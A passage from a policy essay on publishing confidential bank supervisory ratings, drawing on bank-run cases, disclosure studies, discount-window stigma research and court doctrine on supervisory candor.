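The first $10 million of withdrawals comes out of cash and costs the bank nothing. After that, the bank has to sell about $1.18 of loans to raise each dollar, a loss of about 18 cents. The owners' stake is gone once withdrawals reach roughly $67 million, or 74 percent of deposits. Now suppose the bank has the same assets but owes depositors $97 million, so the owners' stake is only $3 million. Withdrawals of $27 million, or 28 percent of deposits, are then enough to wipe it out.

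Both banks started out solvent. If a published rating frightened off a third of depositors, the first bank would take a loss but survive, and the second would fail. Neither would have to sell assets at a loss if it could borrow against its loans, which is what the Federal Reserve's discount window is for.

A depositor at the second bank can safely stay if everyone else does, but should withdraw first if a third of the others are about to withdraw. Chen notes in *Voluntary Disclosure in the Face of Bank runs* that a public signal therefore helps depositors forecast both the value of the bank's assets and what other depositors will do. Some theories imply that silence is best in a crisis, because any public statement could become the focal point for a panic.

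So the first of the four conditions is too strict. A rating might start a run without containing any news, provided that everyone sees it and knows that everyone else has seen it. The banking crisis of March 2023 provides some evidence for this. Research summarized in ABA Banking Journal found that once a bank appeared in the news, investors became much more sensitive to its risks, whether or not its balance sheet was riskier than its peers'. This happened even when the news was stale. The evidence concerns investors in bank securities rather than depositors, but it still casts doubt on the view that publishing an old or guessable rating must be harmless. The research also found a benefit, which was that the trouble did not spread across the whole sector because investors concentrated on a few banks.

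### The 1976 leaks

In January 1976 the Washington Post reported on its front page that two of the country's largest banks, First National City Bank (Citibank) and Chase Manhattan, were on the Comptroller of the Currency's secret list of problem banks. Citibank's chairman flew home from Jamaica on a Sunday, according to Time, and he and Chase's chairman quickly issued rebuttals. The chairman of the Federal Reserve also issued a statement that week, about a Post article on a July 1974 examination of Chase.

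Congress held a hearing within days. The record, House Committee on Government Operations' *Regulation of Problem Banks* (1976), shows how little the "problem bank" label meant. Robert Bloom, the Comptroller's deputy, denied that any "problem bank list" existed. He thought the Post had seen a list of banks whose criticized loans equaled at least 65 percent of their capital. His office looked more closely at those banks, but many well-run banks had passed that threshold during the recession.

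Bloom complained that readers had taken the percentage to mean that most of a bank's loans were bad, when the true share was around 1 to 3 percent. That range looks a little low. The subcommittee's chairman released figures showing that capital at the 20 largest banks averaged 5.8 percent of assets in 1973. At that level, a bank on the 65 percent line would have had criticized loans worth about 3.8 percent of its assets. Still, Bloom was right that readers could easily misunderstand the number, and the Treasury had much the same worry in 1955.

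Neither bank suffered a run, and both stayed in business. Their share prices are a poor measure of the leak's effect, because investors had been worrying about large banks for months before the story appeared.

A second test came that August, when the Federal Reserve itself named a weak bank. It rejected an acquisition by the parent of Bankers Trust, the country's seventh-largest bank, saying the bank was in financial difficulty. The San Francisco Examiner's *Financial problems claimed at big bank* (1976) called this a rare disclosure and noted that Bankers Trust had not been on a January 1975 problem list that newspapers had published. Bankers Trust also survived and remained independent until 1999.

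These cases refute the claim that official bad news about a bank always starts a run, but they can't support much more than that. All three banks were enormous, and their depositors may well have assumed that the government would not let them fail. A mid-sized bank could not have counted on its depositors to be as patient.

### IndyMac

IndyMac was a California savings bank with about $32 billion in assets and $19 billion in deposits. It specialized in mortgages for borrowers who gave little proof of their income, and by 2008 many of those loans were going bad. On June 26 of that year, Senator Charles Schumer of New York released a letter telling the bank's regulators he was worried that IndyMac might collapse and that they were not ready for it.

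Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and on July 11 the government closed the bank. IndyMac's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, called the run the immediate cause of the closure and blamed the letter. Schumer blamed the supervisor for tolerating the bank's loose lending.

The supervisor had a point about timing. After the letter became public, depositors withdrew their money, and the bank closed about two weeks later. Other bad news about mortgages was circulating that summer, so the letter may not have caused all the withdrawals, but it very likely contributed. A senator's letter carries less authority than an examiner's grade, so if the supervisor had published a 5 for IndyMac that June, depositors would probably have left at least as fast.

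But the run argument is about sound banks, and IndyMac was not sound. During the run, customers withdrew about 7 percent of its deposits. The Treasury's inspector general later put the cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $10.7 billion, roughly eight times the amount withdrawn. Even if IndyMac had sold assets at half their value to pay every departing depositor, it would have lost only about $1.3 billion on the sales. The run affected when IndyMac failed, but most of the loss must have come from elsewhere, and the inspector general traced it to the way the bank had lent.

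It did change who bore the losses. Depositors who left early got all of their money. Roughly 10,000 others still had a total of about $1 billion above the insurance limit when the bank closed, and they initially received half of that excess. If officials know a bank is insolvent and say nothing, uninsured depositors who stay take a risk the officials could have warned them about.

### Silicon Valley Bank

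Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, and about 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and wanted to raise new capital. The next day its depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the total. The bank expected them to request another $100 billion the following morning, and regulators closed it.

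The bank's ratings were confidential until the Federal Reserve disclosed them that April in its review of the failure. The bank had a composite rating of 2 until the summer of 2022, when examiners lowered both the composite and the Management score to 3. They also planned to lower its score for interest rate risk, but the bank failed before they did.

A 3 is a poor grade, but it doesn't mean that failure is close. Silicon Valley Bank's published accounts gave more reason to worry. Interest rates had risen sharply, and by the end of 2022 the unrealized losses on bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity were nearly as large as its shareholders' equity. Liberty Street Economics (2025), a New York Fed blog, gauges how risky banks were in that crisis by their share of uninsured deposits and their unrealized losses on securities, both of which Silicon Valley Bank had published.

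Keeping the rating secret therefore did not protect this bank, because its depositors had plenty of other bad news. The other bank failures that spring are even more awkward for supervisors. According to *Depositor discipline and the banking panic of 2023*, two of those banks held satisfactory grades, and one, First Republic, was deeply insolvent while its official capital ratios still counted as "well capitalized". If regulators had published those grades, they would have been telling depositors not to worry.

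*How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that supervisors who keep their concerns to themselves prevent investors from offering solutions, and that the longer they withhold bad news, the more damage it does. On this view, if supervisors had published Silicon Valley Bank's 3 in August 2022, the bank might have raised capital months earlier and on better terms, and some customers might have moved part of their cash without panic. Better Markets (2023), an advocacy group, drew a similar lesson and called for more public enforcement actions.

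The run might instead have come in August. Interest rates had already risen considerably by then, the deposits were just as uninsured, and many of the depositors knew each other. One bank can't settle this, and no one can count the runs that secrecy has prevented. Silicon Valley Bank is good evidence that secrecy is not enough to prevent a run, but much weaker evidence that publication would be safe.

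### When Congress made enforcement orders public

The best evidence on publication comes from a change in the law. In 1989, during a severe banking crisis, Congress required supervisors to publish their formal orders against troubled banks, and in 1990 it closed a loophole for written agreements. These orders came close to revealing a rating, since 89 percent of the 2,398 that the FDIC issued on safety grounds between 1980 and 1995 went to banks rated 4 or 5.

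Jordan, Peek and Rosengren (1999), in *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis*, measured how share prices reacted to news of formal orders against banks. They collected orders from 1989 to 1994 against banks with at least $300 million in assets and found the date on which news of each first appeared. Their final sample was 35 publicly traded parent companies. For each company, they compared the shares' actual movement over the three days around the announcement with an estimate of how they would normally have moved with the market.

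The shares fell by about 5 percent more than expected. Over a month they fell by 8 to 9 percent relative to the market or to other banks. The average change in deposits during the quarter of the announcement was as follows:

| Type of deposit | Average change |
|---|---|
| Checking and similar accounts | +1.8% |
| Savings | −2.6% |
| Small time deposits | +0.4% |
| Large time deposits | −10.3% |
| All deposits | −1.7% |

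Time deposits are left with a bank for a fixed period, and most of the large ones were above the insurance limit. Holders of these large deposits clearly reacted. But only three companies lost more than 10 percent of total deposits. The one with the largest fall, 20 percent, had lost a single huge depositor for unrelated reasons. The other two were cutting the rates they paid, which a bank desperate to keep its customers would not do.

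Investors also seem to have distinguished between banks. Shares fell most where managers had not yet admitted to trouble. They fell by 8.4 percent at the four companies that had reported no quarterly losses in the previous year, and by only 1.4 percent at the nine that had reported three. The effect on other banks was small, except where they resembled the one making the announcement. When Bank of Boston and Bank of New England announced their orders in 1989, shares of the New England banks with the most commercial property loans fell by about 6 percent, while those with the fewest barely moved. Each group had only seven banks, but in a general panic shares in both would have fallen.

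Jordan and colleagues conclude that disclosure was not destabilizing, which seems right for the banks they studied. Lopez reports that Gilbert and Vaughan also found no flight of deposits and no dramatic rise in deposit rates after public orders. He suggests that deposit insurance is the likely reason.

The result should be extended cautiously because the sample is small and leaves out four companies whose shares had already fallen below $2. Excluding them made statistical sense, but they were probably among the weakest banks. Quarterly deposit figures can also miss a week of heavy withdrawals. Without a comparison group of similar banks whose orders stayed secret, the figures cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being in trouble.

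A more serious limit is that most deposits at these banks were insured. Judging from the figures, large time deposits made up only about an eighth of the total, so when they fell by 10 percent, the average bank lost little more than 1 percent of its funding. With the same reaction, a bank with 94 percent of its deposits uninsured would have lost more than 9 percent in a quarter. It might have survived that painful loss, but Silicon Valley Bank's depositors took out far more in a day, using phones and computers that customers in 1990 did not have.

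Bank of New England, which was in the sample, did eventually suffer a run, but more than a year after its order became public. The bank set off the run by announcing a loss large enough to wipe out its capital. In January 1991 depositors withdrew about $1 billion in two days, and the government seized the bank.

A published bad rating would therefore be unlikely to start a run at an ordinary bank with mostly insured deposits. The risk is real at a bank that depends on uninsured money and has little capital to absorb losses from selling assets quickly. Such banks exist, and a rule that covered every bank would have to allow for them.

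### When silence protects banks, and when it hurts them

Economists have another argument for keeping ratings confidential, which does not depend on depositors panicking. Suppose four banks each need to borrow $100 million for a year. At the end of the year, three of them will have assets worth $110 million and one will have $90 million. Lenders know this, but they don't know which bank will have the $90 million.

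If nobody publishes a rating, lenders can break even by asking every bank to promise to repay $103.3 million. Three banks pay in full, the fourth pays only $90 million, and the total is $400 million. All four stay open because the strong banks have each paid an extra $3.3 million to cover the weak one, much as they would under an insurance scheme. If the supervisor publishes ratings, the strong banks can borrow more cheaply and the weak one can't borrow at all.

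Whether this is an improvement depends on why the fourth bank is weak. If its managers are reckless, cutting off their funding is what market discipline is supposed to do, and the threat may make other managers more careful. If the bank was merely unlucky, and closing it early would reduce the value of its assets from $90 million to $70 million, publishing the rating destroys $20 million. It also removes insurance against bad luck that every bank would have wanted before it knew how it would fare.

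Now suppose times are worse, and two banks will have $110 million and two will have $80 million. The average is only $95 million, so lenders who cannot tell the banks apart would not expect to be fully repaid, whatever the banks promised. Without ratings, they would lend to none of the four. Publishing ratings would let the two strong banks borrow and survive. Keeping ratings confidential therefore helps when the average bank is sound, but becomes dangerous when lenders start to doubt that it is.

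In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014), Goldstein and Sapra consider whether supervisors should publish their estimates of how banks would fare in a severe recession. They accept that disclosure can strengthen discipline, but say its drawbacks include the loss of risk-sharing and the danger that investors will put too much weight on a public signal. Prescott argues in *Should bank supervisors disclose information about their banks?* (2008) that publication can also make the information harder for supervisors to collect.

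A supervisor that published ratings only in bad times would alarm depositors, who would take the decision to publish as a sign that it doubted the system. Publishing on a fixed schedule would avoid this, but the supervisor would then have to publish even in quarters when silence would have saved a bank.

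## Stigma and the Federal Reserve's discount window

Many banks would rather pay more to borrow elsewhere than use the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks against collateral. They fear that anyone who learned of the loan would take it as a sign of trouble. Supporters of confidential ratings similarly argue that disclosing a bad grade or a high premium could mark a bank as weak and raise its costs, even without starting a run. The discount window is a good place to test this argument because economists can estimate how much extra banks pay to avoid borrowing there.

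### What a bank would pay to stay away

*Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) defines a bank's stigma as the highest spread above the window's main lending rate that the bank would pay to avoid borrowing there. Outsiders cannot observe this maximum, only realized stigma, which is the spread above the window's rate that a bank actually pays another lender.

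For example, a bank that would pay up to 4.30 percent to avoid a window that charges 4.00 percent has a stigma of 30 basis points. Its realized stigma depends on the rates other lenders offer.

| Best rate from other lenders | Where the bank borrows | Realized stigma |
|---|---|---|
| 3.90% | Other lenders | None |
| 4.10% | Other lenders | 10 basis points |
| 4.25% | Other lenders | 25 basis points |
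| 4.50% | The window | None |

The bank is equally reluctant in all four rows. Realized stigma is therefore only a minimum estimate of stigma, and it can rise from 10 to 25 basis points only because lenders have become more nervous about the bank. In the last row the bank uses the window despite considerable stigma, so heavy borrowing doesn't prove that stigma has gone.

### Primary and secondary credit

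The window makes two main kinds of loan, and a bank's confidential rating largely decides which kind it can have. The Federal Reserve's *The Primary and Secondary Credit Programs* gives the terms:

| | Primary credit | Secondary credit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual borrower | A bank with a composite CAMELS rating of 3 or better and at least adequate capital | A bank that does not qualify for primary credit |
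| Interest rate | Tied to the Fed's target range for overnight rates | Primary rate plus 50 basis points |
| Length of loan | Up to 90 days | Usually overnight |
| Use of the money | Generally unrestricted | Short-term backup, or the orderly closure of a failing bank |
| Questions asked | Ordinarily none | Enough to establish the bank's condition and why it needs the loan |

The extra 50 basis points matter little, since they come to about $700 a night on a $50 million loan. The loan's category is more revealing, because anyone who learned that an adequately capitalized bank had taken secondary credit could infer that its composite rating was probably a 4 or 5.

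The Fed created the two categories in 2003 to make borrowing less embarrassing for sound banks. *Stigma and the discount window* (Carlson and Rose, 2017) explains that discount window loans previously had below-market rates. To stop banks from borrowing cheaply and relending the money at a profit, the Fed made them try their usual lenders first. A bank that borrowed from the window had therefore already revealed to those lenders that it was short of money, and anyone who noticed the loan could guess that the lenders had turned it down.

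The 2003 reform raised the discount rate above market rates, dropped the requirement that banks seek funds elsewhere first, and reserved primary credit for sound banks. A primary credit loan therefore showed that supervisors thought reasonably well of the borrower. This reassured other lenders only as long as they trusted the supervisors' judgment. Carlson and Rose think lenders trusted it less during the 2007–2009 crisis, when a bank's condition could change quickly.

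### Why stigma lasts

The reform also left a more basic problem in place. When strong banks rarely borrow from the window, borrowing suggests that a bank is weak. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, 20 are weak, and outsiders don't know which. If weak banks borrow half the time and strong banks borrow 5 percent of the time, then on average 10 weak banks and 4 strong ones borrow, and the probability that a borrower is weak is 10/14, or 71 percent. If strong banks borrowed 40 percent of the time, 32 of them would borrow on average, and the probability would drop to 10/42, or 24 percent, barely above the 20 percent for a bank picked at random.

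Weak banks behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from strong banks, whose behavior depends on what lenders infer. Suppose lenders can see which banks borrow, and charge a bank they know is weak 100 basis points more than one they know is strong. If they are unsure, they charge a share of that premium equal to the probability that the bank is weak.

| | Strong banks borrow 5% of the time | Strong banks borrow 40% of the time |
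|---|---|---|
| Chance that a borrower is weak | 71% | 24% |
| Chance that a non-borrower is weak | 12% | 17% |
| Extra cost of using the window | About 60 basis points | About 7 basis points |

A strong bank that could save 20 basis points by using the window would stay away in the first case and borrow in the second. Each pattern therefore sustains itself, and a single strong bank cannot shift the market from the first to the second.

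Stigma should disappear when everyone knows that a bank's reason for borrowing has nothing to do with its health. As examples, Carlson and Rose cite the surges in borrowing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which disrupted the payment system, and after the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States.

Stigma should also disappear if nobody could find out who had borrowed. The Fed does not name borrowers at the time, but Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, list several occasions when their identities became known. In August 2007 the Financial Times reported that Deutsche Bank had used the window one business day earlier. In Britain, the BBC revealed that the Bank of England was lending to Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, and an official report later blamed the leak for contributing to Northern Rock's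 collapse. Lenders can also guess who borrowed from market activity or from the totals the Fed publishes every week.

### The lists of 1932

The clearest case of unexpected publicity comes from the Great Depression. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal agency, began lending to banks in February 1932. It kept their names secret and used codes in messages to its local offices. On August 22, the clerk of the House of Representatives began publishing partial lists of the borrowers on his own initiative, as Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017) recount in *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*.

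Anbil (2017), in *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis*, compared listed banks with unlisted ones and found that depositors withdrew more from the listed banks. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, cites an estimate from an early version of Anbil's work that the ratio of deposits to assets fell 5 to 7 percent. That loss was serious but not ruinous for most banks, and it happened during the worst banking crisis in US history, before federal deposit insurance existed. The stigma also faded for banks on the early lists once later lists named others.

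The lists also changed who borrowed from the RFC. Banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System could instead use the discount window, which stayed confidential and charged at least a percentage point less but required better collateral. In *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, Anbil and Vossmeyer studied national banks in the Fed's Atlanta district, the only district whose lending records from the period they could obtain. Before the leak, 45 percent of the borrowing banks had used the RFC. Afterward, among borrowers that the lists had not named, a third (44 banks) used the RFC and the other 88 used only the window.

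The accounts of these two groups looked much alike in December 1931, when each had capital equal to 13 percent of its assets. Two years later, the RFC's borrowers held 12 percentage points less in US Treasury securities, relative to deposits, than the banks that had used only the window, after allowing for other differences. Anbil and Vossmeyer conclude that stronger banks had left the RFC and weaker ones had stayed. A bank's choice of lender thus revealed information about its strength that its accounts had not.

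This fits the arithmetic of self-sustaining stigma well, but the RFC's looser collateral rules could also explain it. A bank with few Treasury securities had little to offer the discount window, so it might have stayed with the RFC whether or not it feared publicity. The statistical model accounts for banks choosing their lender, but data on one district's national banks are limited evidence for a general rule.

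The banks on the lists fared worst. Their loans shrank by about 15 percentage points compared with those of banks that used only the window, according to the 2017 paper by Anbil and Vossmeyer. They were also 52 percent more likely to borrow from the RFC after publication, perhaps because their borrowing was already public.

### What banks paid in 2007 and 2008

When credit became scarce in 2007, banks avoided the discount window even after the Fed halved its penalty over the target rate and offered longer loans. That December the Fed introduced the Term Auction Facility, which lent to the same banks against the same collateral but was meant to carry no stigma. The Fed announced a fixed sum in advance and banks bid for it. The Fed accepted the highest bids until the money ran out, and every winner paid the lowest accepted rate. The money arrived three days after the auction, so nobody could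 take a bid as a sign that a bank needed cash immediately. No bank could receive more than a tenth of the total, so a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners.

The auctions also gave economists an unusually good measure of stigma. A bank could get a 28-day loan from the window on terms at least as good as the auction's, because it could repay a window loan early. So a bank that didn't mind using the window had no reason to risk paying more by bidding above the window's rate, since it could borrow from the window if it lost the auction.

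Armantier and colleagues found that more than half of the bidders between December 2007 and September 2008 bid above the window's rate. About half of those did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. On average, banks were willing to pay about 44 basis points to avoid the window, and the researchers found similar premiums in two private lending markets. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the premium rose to 126 basis points across funding sources, and to at least 143 in the auctions alone.

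On a 28-day loan of $1 billion, 44 basis points come to about $340,000, a substantial sum. Because the auctions show what banks offered to pay as well as what they ended up paying, the estimate measures stigma more directly than a comparison of market rates can.

Banks outside the New York district showed stigma more often. At the time, the Fed published its weekly lending totals by district, and a large loan is easier to trace in a district with few large banks, so fear of detection probably contributed to banks' reluctance to use the window. But if stigma depends on who else borrows, a bank's stigma should have fallen after more of its peers had borrowed, and it did not. Perhaps banks could not see their peers' borrowing any better than lenders could, or perhaps they avoided the window more from habit than from calculation.

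### Stigma from 2014 to 2024

The 2024 study by Armantier and colleagues, revised in March 2026, uses better data. Since 2014, all but the smallest banks have had to report each loan they take in the federal funds market, where banks borrow overnight without collateral. The researchers counted how much of this borrowing US banks did at rates above the discount window's. Small banks here are those with less than $50 billion in assets.

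| Period | Share above the window's rate, all US banks | Share, small US banks | Average premium, all US banks (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 to March 10, 2020 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0 |
| September 16–17, 2019 | 6.6% | 13.1% | 36.4 |
| March 11–31, 2020 | 38.0% | 43.1% | 4.4 |
| April 2020 to June 2022 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.0 |
| July 2022 to March 8, 2023 | 14.6% | 27.2% | 9.5 |
| March 9 to May 31, 2023 | 12.0% | 34.8% | 21.7 |
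| June 2023 to July 1, 2024 | 19.0% | 48.6% | 12.8 |

A cash shortage pushed up overnight rates on two days in September 2019, and some banks paid heavily to avoid borrowing from the discount window. Realized stigma returned when the pandemic began and then faded. It reappeared eight months before the bank failures of March 2023 and persisted for more than a year after them.

However, the early and late rows are not fully comparable, because the window's rate stood 50 basis points above the Fed's target range until March 2020, when the Fed removed that margin. A loan at a rate slightly above the range would count as realized stigma in 2023 but not in 2018. The near-zero figure for the early years may reflect the window's higher rate rather than banks being less worried about stigma.

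Surprisingly, banks that had paid extra to avoid the window failed more often than banks that had borrowed from it. Over the ten years, 2.4 percent of the banks that had paid extra failed, compared with 0.4 percent of those that had borrowed and 0.7 percent of all banks in the sample. Of 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023, nine had paid extra to avoid the window in the previous 90 days, and one had borrowed from it.

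These figures are evidence against the belief that ordinary use of the window is a sign of impending failure. Taken literally, they also imply that lenders should welcome the news that a bank has used the window and worry about one that pays more to avoid it, but there are three reasons to be careful about that conclusion. The study covers only primary credit, for which a bank usually needs a rating of 3 or better, so the screening has already removed many of the banks most likely to fail. Lenders also charge shaky banks more, which alone can push a bank's borrowing rate above the window's. And the 2.4 percent probably represents only a handful of failures, since the smallest banks don't report their trades.

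If that belief is wrong, Armantier and colleagues suspect that it persists out of habit. Before 2003, banks taught their staff to do everything they could to avoid the window, and laboratory experiments suggest that such a norm can outlast the reason for it. In Armantier and colleagues' data, a bank that had paid a premium in one month was about 37 percentage points more likely to pay one on any given day in the next month.

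### Doubts about the evidence

Hal Scott, who heads the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, doubts that economists have shown that stigma keeps banks away from the window. In *Stigma and the Discount Window*, Scott (2026) points out that window loans require collateral and federal funds loans do not, so a bank might reasonably pay more for a federal funds loan. Loans at these higher rates made up only 1.6 percent of federal funds borrowing between June 2023 and July 2024, once foreign banks are included. Banks can also borrow from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a government-sponsored network of lenders that usually charge less than the window. The Home Loan Banks had about $463 billion in loans outstanding in early 2026, compared with $5.2 billion at the window in August.

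Armantier and colleagues partly address the question of collateral. During the 2023 turmoil, banks that borrowed elsewhere at a premium could have borrowed 76 percent of that money from the window against collateral they had already pledged there. About two-thirds of the collateral behind window loans that year was hard-to-sell assets that private lenders typically refuse, so banks gave up very little by pledging it. The researchers also found premiums in other markets, including some where borrowers post collateral.

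Even so, Scott's doubts are somewhat persuasive for the recent period because the sums are so small. In the year after the 2023 turmoil, small US banks borrowed about $1.3 billion a day at an average of 13 basis points above the window's rate. The premium cost them about $1.7 million in total over the year. The study's estimate is about 300 times larger, apparently because it counts a full year's interest on each overnight loan. For a bank borrowing $10 million, the premium is about $36 a night.

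A bank's treasurer might pay $36 just to avoid an unfamiliar procedure. Gibson (2026), a vice president of the Atlanta Fed, admits in *Replacing the Glass* that until recently banks still requested loans by telephone and had to work through "paper-heavy collateral requirements". The evidence from 2007 and 2008 is much harder to explain this way, because the premiums were several times larger and the auctions used the same collateral as the window.

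Scott also asks whether stigma makes banks fail. No study he knows of shows that it does, and the events of March 2023 suggest that desperate banks quickly overcome their reluctance to borrow. Silicon Valley Bank tried to borrow from the window before it failed. Total borrowing from the window rose from $4.6 billion on March 9 to $152 billion on March 15. First Republic alone borrowed as much as $109 billion overnight, but still failed on May 1.

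Scott blames operational problems and the Fed's collateral policies for Silicon Valley Bank's failure to get a loan. The bank had pledged too little collateral in advance. But a bank that expects never to use the window has little reason to prepare for it, so reluctance to borrow in calm times could still leave it unable to borrow in a crisis. Nobody has yet separated the effect of this reluctance from that of ordinary poor planning.

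### The case for lending in secret

Gary Gorton and Guillermo Ordoñez go further than most defenders of confidentiality, arguing in their 2020 article *Fighting Crises with Secrecy* that emergency lending calms a crisis partly because its recipients are secret. Depositors know that some banks have exchanged doubtful assets for sound ones from the central bank, but not which banks, so they think better of the average bank and have less reason to run on any of them. In this account, stigma is useful because it discourages borrowers from revealing themselves.

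An episode from 1933 lends this some support. After that year's national bank holiday, New York's state regulator stopped publishing the balance sheets of state-chartered banks for two years, while the regulator of national banks did not. Anderson and Copeland (2019), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, found that the state banks lost significantly fewer deposits than the national banks in 1933. The difference disappeared in 1934, after federal deposit insurance began. Secrecy seems to have helped most when depositors had no other protection, which matches the evidence on runs at banks with large uninsured deposits.

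This theory is in tension with the Fed's aims, because the Fed wants sound banks to feel comfortable borrowing at the window, while Gorton and Ordoñez want every borrower to fear being exposed. Both aims depend on keeping borrowers' names secret, but only the Fed's would also benefit if strong banks announced their borrowing.

### Remedies

The Term Auction Facility has been the most successful remedy so far. Carlson and Rose report that it lent far more than primary credit did, and cite research finding that it eased strain in lending between banks. But a bank that needed money the same day could not use it, and the auctions may have worsened the stigma of primary credit by making it look like the fallback for banks too risky for an auction loan. The Fed ended the auctions in 2010.

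On March 17, 2020, the eight largest US banks announced that they had all borrowed from the window, and JPMorgan Chase's finance chief spoke of a wish to "break the stigma". In terms of the arithmetic above, they were trying to raise the share of strong borrowers all at once, which no bank could do alone. The announcement had little immediate effect. Three days later, 83 percent of US banks' federal funds borrowing was at rates above the window's, although none of the eight borrowed at those rates. Because the big banks were known to be borrowing to make a point, a smaller bank that needed cash could not easily hide among them.

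The Fed also made its weekly reports less detailed in 2020, replacing the figures for each district with a national total. This should have helped banks in small districts most. Yet Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in a March 2026 speech that even the weekly total makes borrowing potentially detectable (InsuranceNewsNet, *Liquidity Resiliency, Financial Stability, and the Role of the Federal Reserve*).

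The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Fed to name each discount window borrower after about two years. Lawmakers chose the delay because lenders were unlikely to care about loans that old. Carlson and Rose think some banks may still not use the window, to avoid having to explain their borrowing later. It is hard to tell how much the requirement deters banks, since stigma was already high in 2007 and 2008, before the law existed.

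Some reformers would require banks to borrow from the window regularly, so that a loan would no longer stand out. Armantier has tested this idea in laboratory experiments. According to MNI's *Mandate No Cure For Discount Window Stigma*, compulsory borrowing might ensure that banks know how to use the window but might not be enough to end the stigma, and even making the window free might not fully remove it. Laboratory subjects may behave differently from bank treasurers, but the result is consistent with what happened in 2020.

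Regulators require large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. Newer proposals would count a bank's capacity to borrow from the discount window toward that requirement. Bautzer (2026), in *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window*, reported in October that a coming revision would take the window into account, which might help to overcome stigma. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the present rules have "entrenched discount window stigma" by making banks use up their own reserves first, according to American Banker's *Fed's Bowman sets her sights on discount window reform*. Koroes (2026), in *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform*, reports that Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, thinks it would be "unwise" to count unused borrowing capacity. The FDIC's chairman, Travis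 Hill, has floated the change but concedes that the stigma problem remains unsolved, according to Ni (2026), in *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*.

The Fed has also built an online portal where banks can request primary credit, but Gibson notes that they must still request secondary credit by phone.

On February 9, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the *Bringing the Discount Window into the 21st Century Act*. It would give the Fed 240 days to review the window, including ways to reduce stigma, and a year to send Congress its findings and a plan to fix any problems. The Fed could use a confidential annex for information that might endanger a bank. The Senate referred the bill to its banking committee, according to the legislative tracker wtfvote.us, and does not appear to have acted on it since.

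### A chosen loan and an assigned premium

A bank chooses to borrow from the discount window, and the choice suggests that it needs money. Every insured bank has to pay for deposit insurance, so paying a premium reveals nothing about a bank. But if the FDIC published how much each bank pays, outsiders would learn the FDIC's opinion of each one.

Strong banks helped create the discount window's stigma by staying away, which they could not do with a compulsory premium. But an assigned label can still do lasting harm. After the 1933 bank holiday, officials decided when each bank could reopen. Jaremski and Richardson found that banks that reopened quickly received more deposits than those that reopened a few weeks later, and that the stigma of reopening late lasted through the decade. Many of the late banks may really have been weaker, but a decade is a long time for a delay of weeks to matter.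 Banks could not avoid the officials' decision in the way they can avoid the discount window, by paying a few basis points more to borrow elsewhere.

A voluntary insurance scheme would combine the two effects. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 200 are risky. An insurer assesses every firm that joins and charges a high rate to 80 percent of the risky ones and, mistakenly, to 10 percent of the safe ones. The table compares a compulsory scheme with a voluntary one that attracts half of the risky firms but only 5 percent of the safe ones.

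| | Compulsory scheme | Voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Risky firms in the scheme | 200 | 100 |
| Safe firms in the scheme | 800 | 40 |
| Chance that a firm paying the high rate is risky | 67% | 95% |
| Chance that a firm paying the low rate is risky | 5% | 36% |

The insurer is equally accurate in both schemes. But in the voluntary one, even a firm charged the low rate looks more likely to be risky than a firm picked at random, whose chance is 20 percent. A safe firm would have good reason to stay out, just as strong banks avoid the discount window.

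Joining could also become a sign that a firm is low-risk. If the insurer turned away the riskiest applicants, or if only firms confident of a low rate applied, outsiders would worry about the firms that stayed out. A public insurer would therefore have to make the scheme compulsory if it wanted an AI developer's published rate to convey only the insurer's own assessment.

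## Would publication make banks and examiners less frank?

Publication might also make the ratings worse. Examiners learn much from talking to bankers, and a bank that expects the public to see its grade may tell them less. Examiners may also write more cautiously and let the prospect of press coverage influence their grades. Courts and regulators usually combine these two predictions into one argument about supervisory candor, which means frank exchange between a firm and its examiners and frank writing by examiners. The evidence on bankers is quite different from the evidence on examiners, so it helps to consider the two predictions separately.

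### The argument in the courts

The standard statement of the argument comes from a lawsuit by shareholders of Fleet/Norstar Financial Group, who accused the company of playing down its bad property loans in 1989 and 1990. They demanded its examination reports from the OCC and the Federal Reserve. The federal appeals court's decision, *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (D.C. Circuit, 1992), describes supervision as a continuous, informal exchange in which examiners comment and the bank responds. The court said managers must be "open and forthcoming" and examiners must be "frank in expressing their concerns", and it thought both would be less candid without confidentiality. It supported this with earlier judgments, not evidence about how bankers behave.

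The court applied the bank examination privilege, which lets regulators withhold examiners' opinions and recommendations from people who are suing a bank. A judge can override the privilege after weighing several factors, including the material's relevance and the risk of "future timidity by government employees". The privilege does not cover facts, so the court ordered the agencies to hand over the factual parts of their notes from interviews with Fleet's staff. The privilege therefore protects what examiners thought of the bank better than what bankers told them, which is odd for a doctrine about candor.

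According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act, courts have found that the Act's bank exemption is meant both to prevent unwarranted runs and to protect the relationship between banks and their supervisors. Courts have let agencies withhold even the records of banks that no longer operate. A closed bank can't suffer a run, so the main reason for keeping its records secret must be to protect candor between banks and supervisors.

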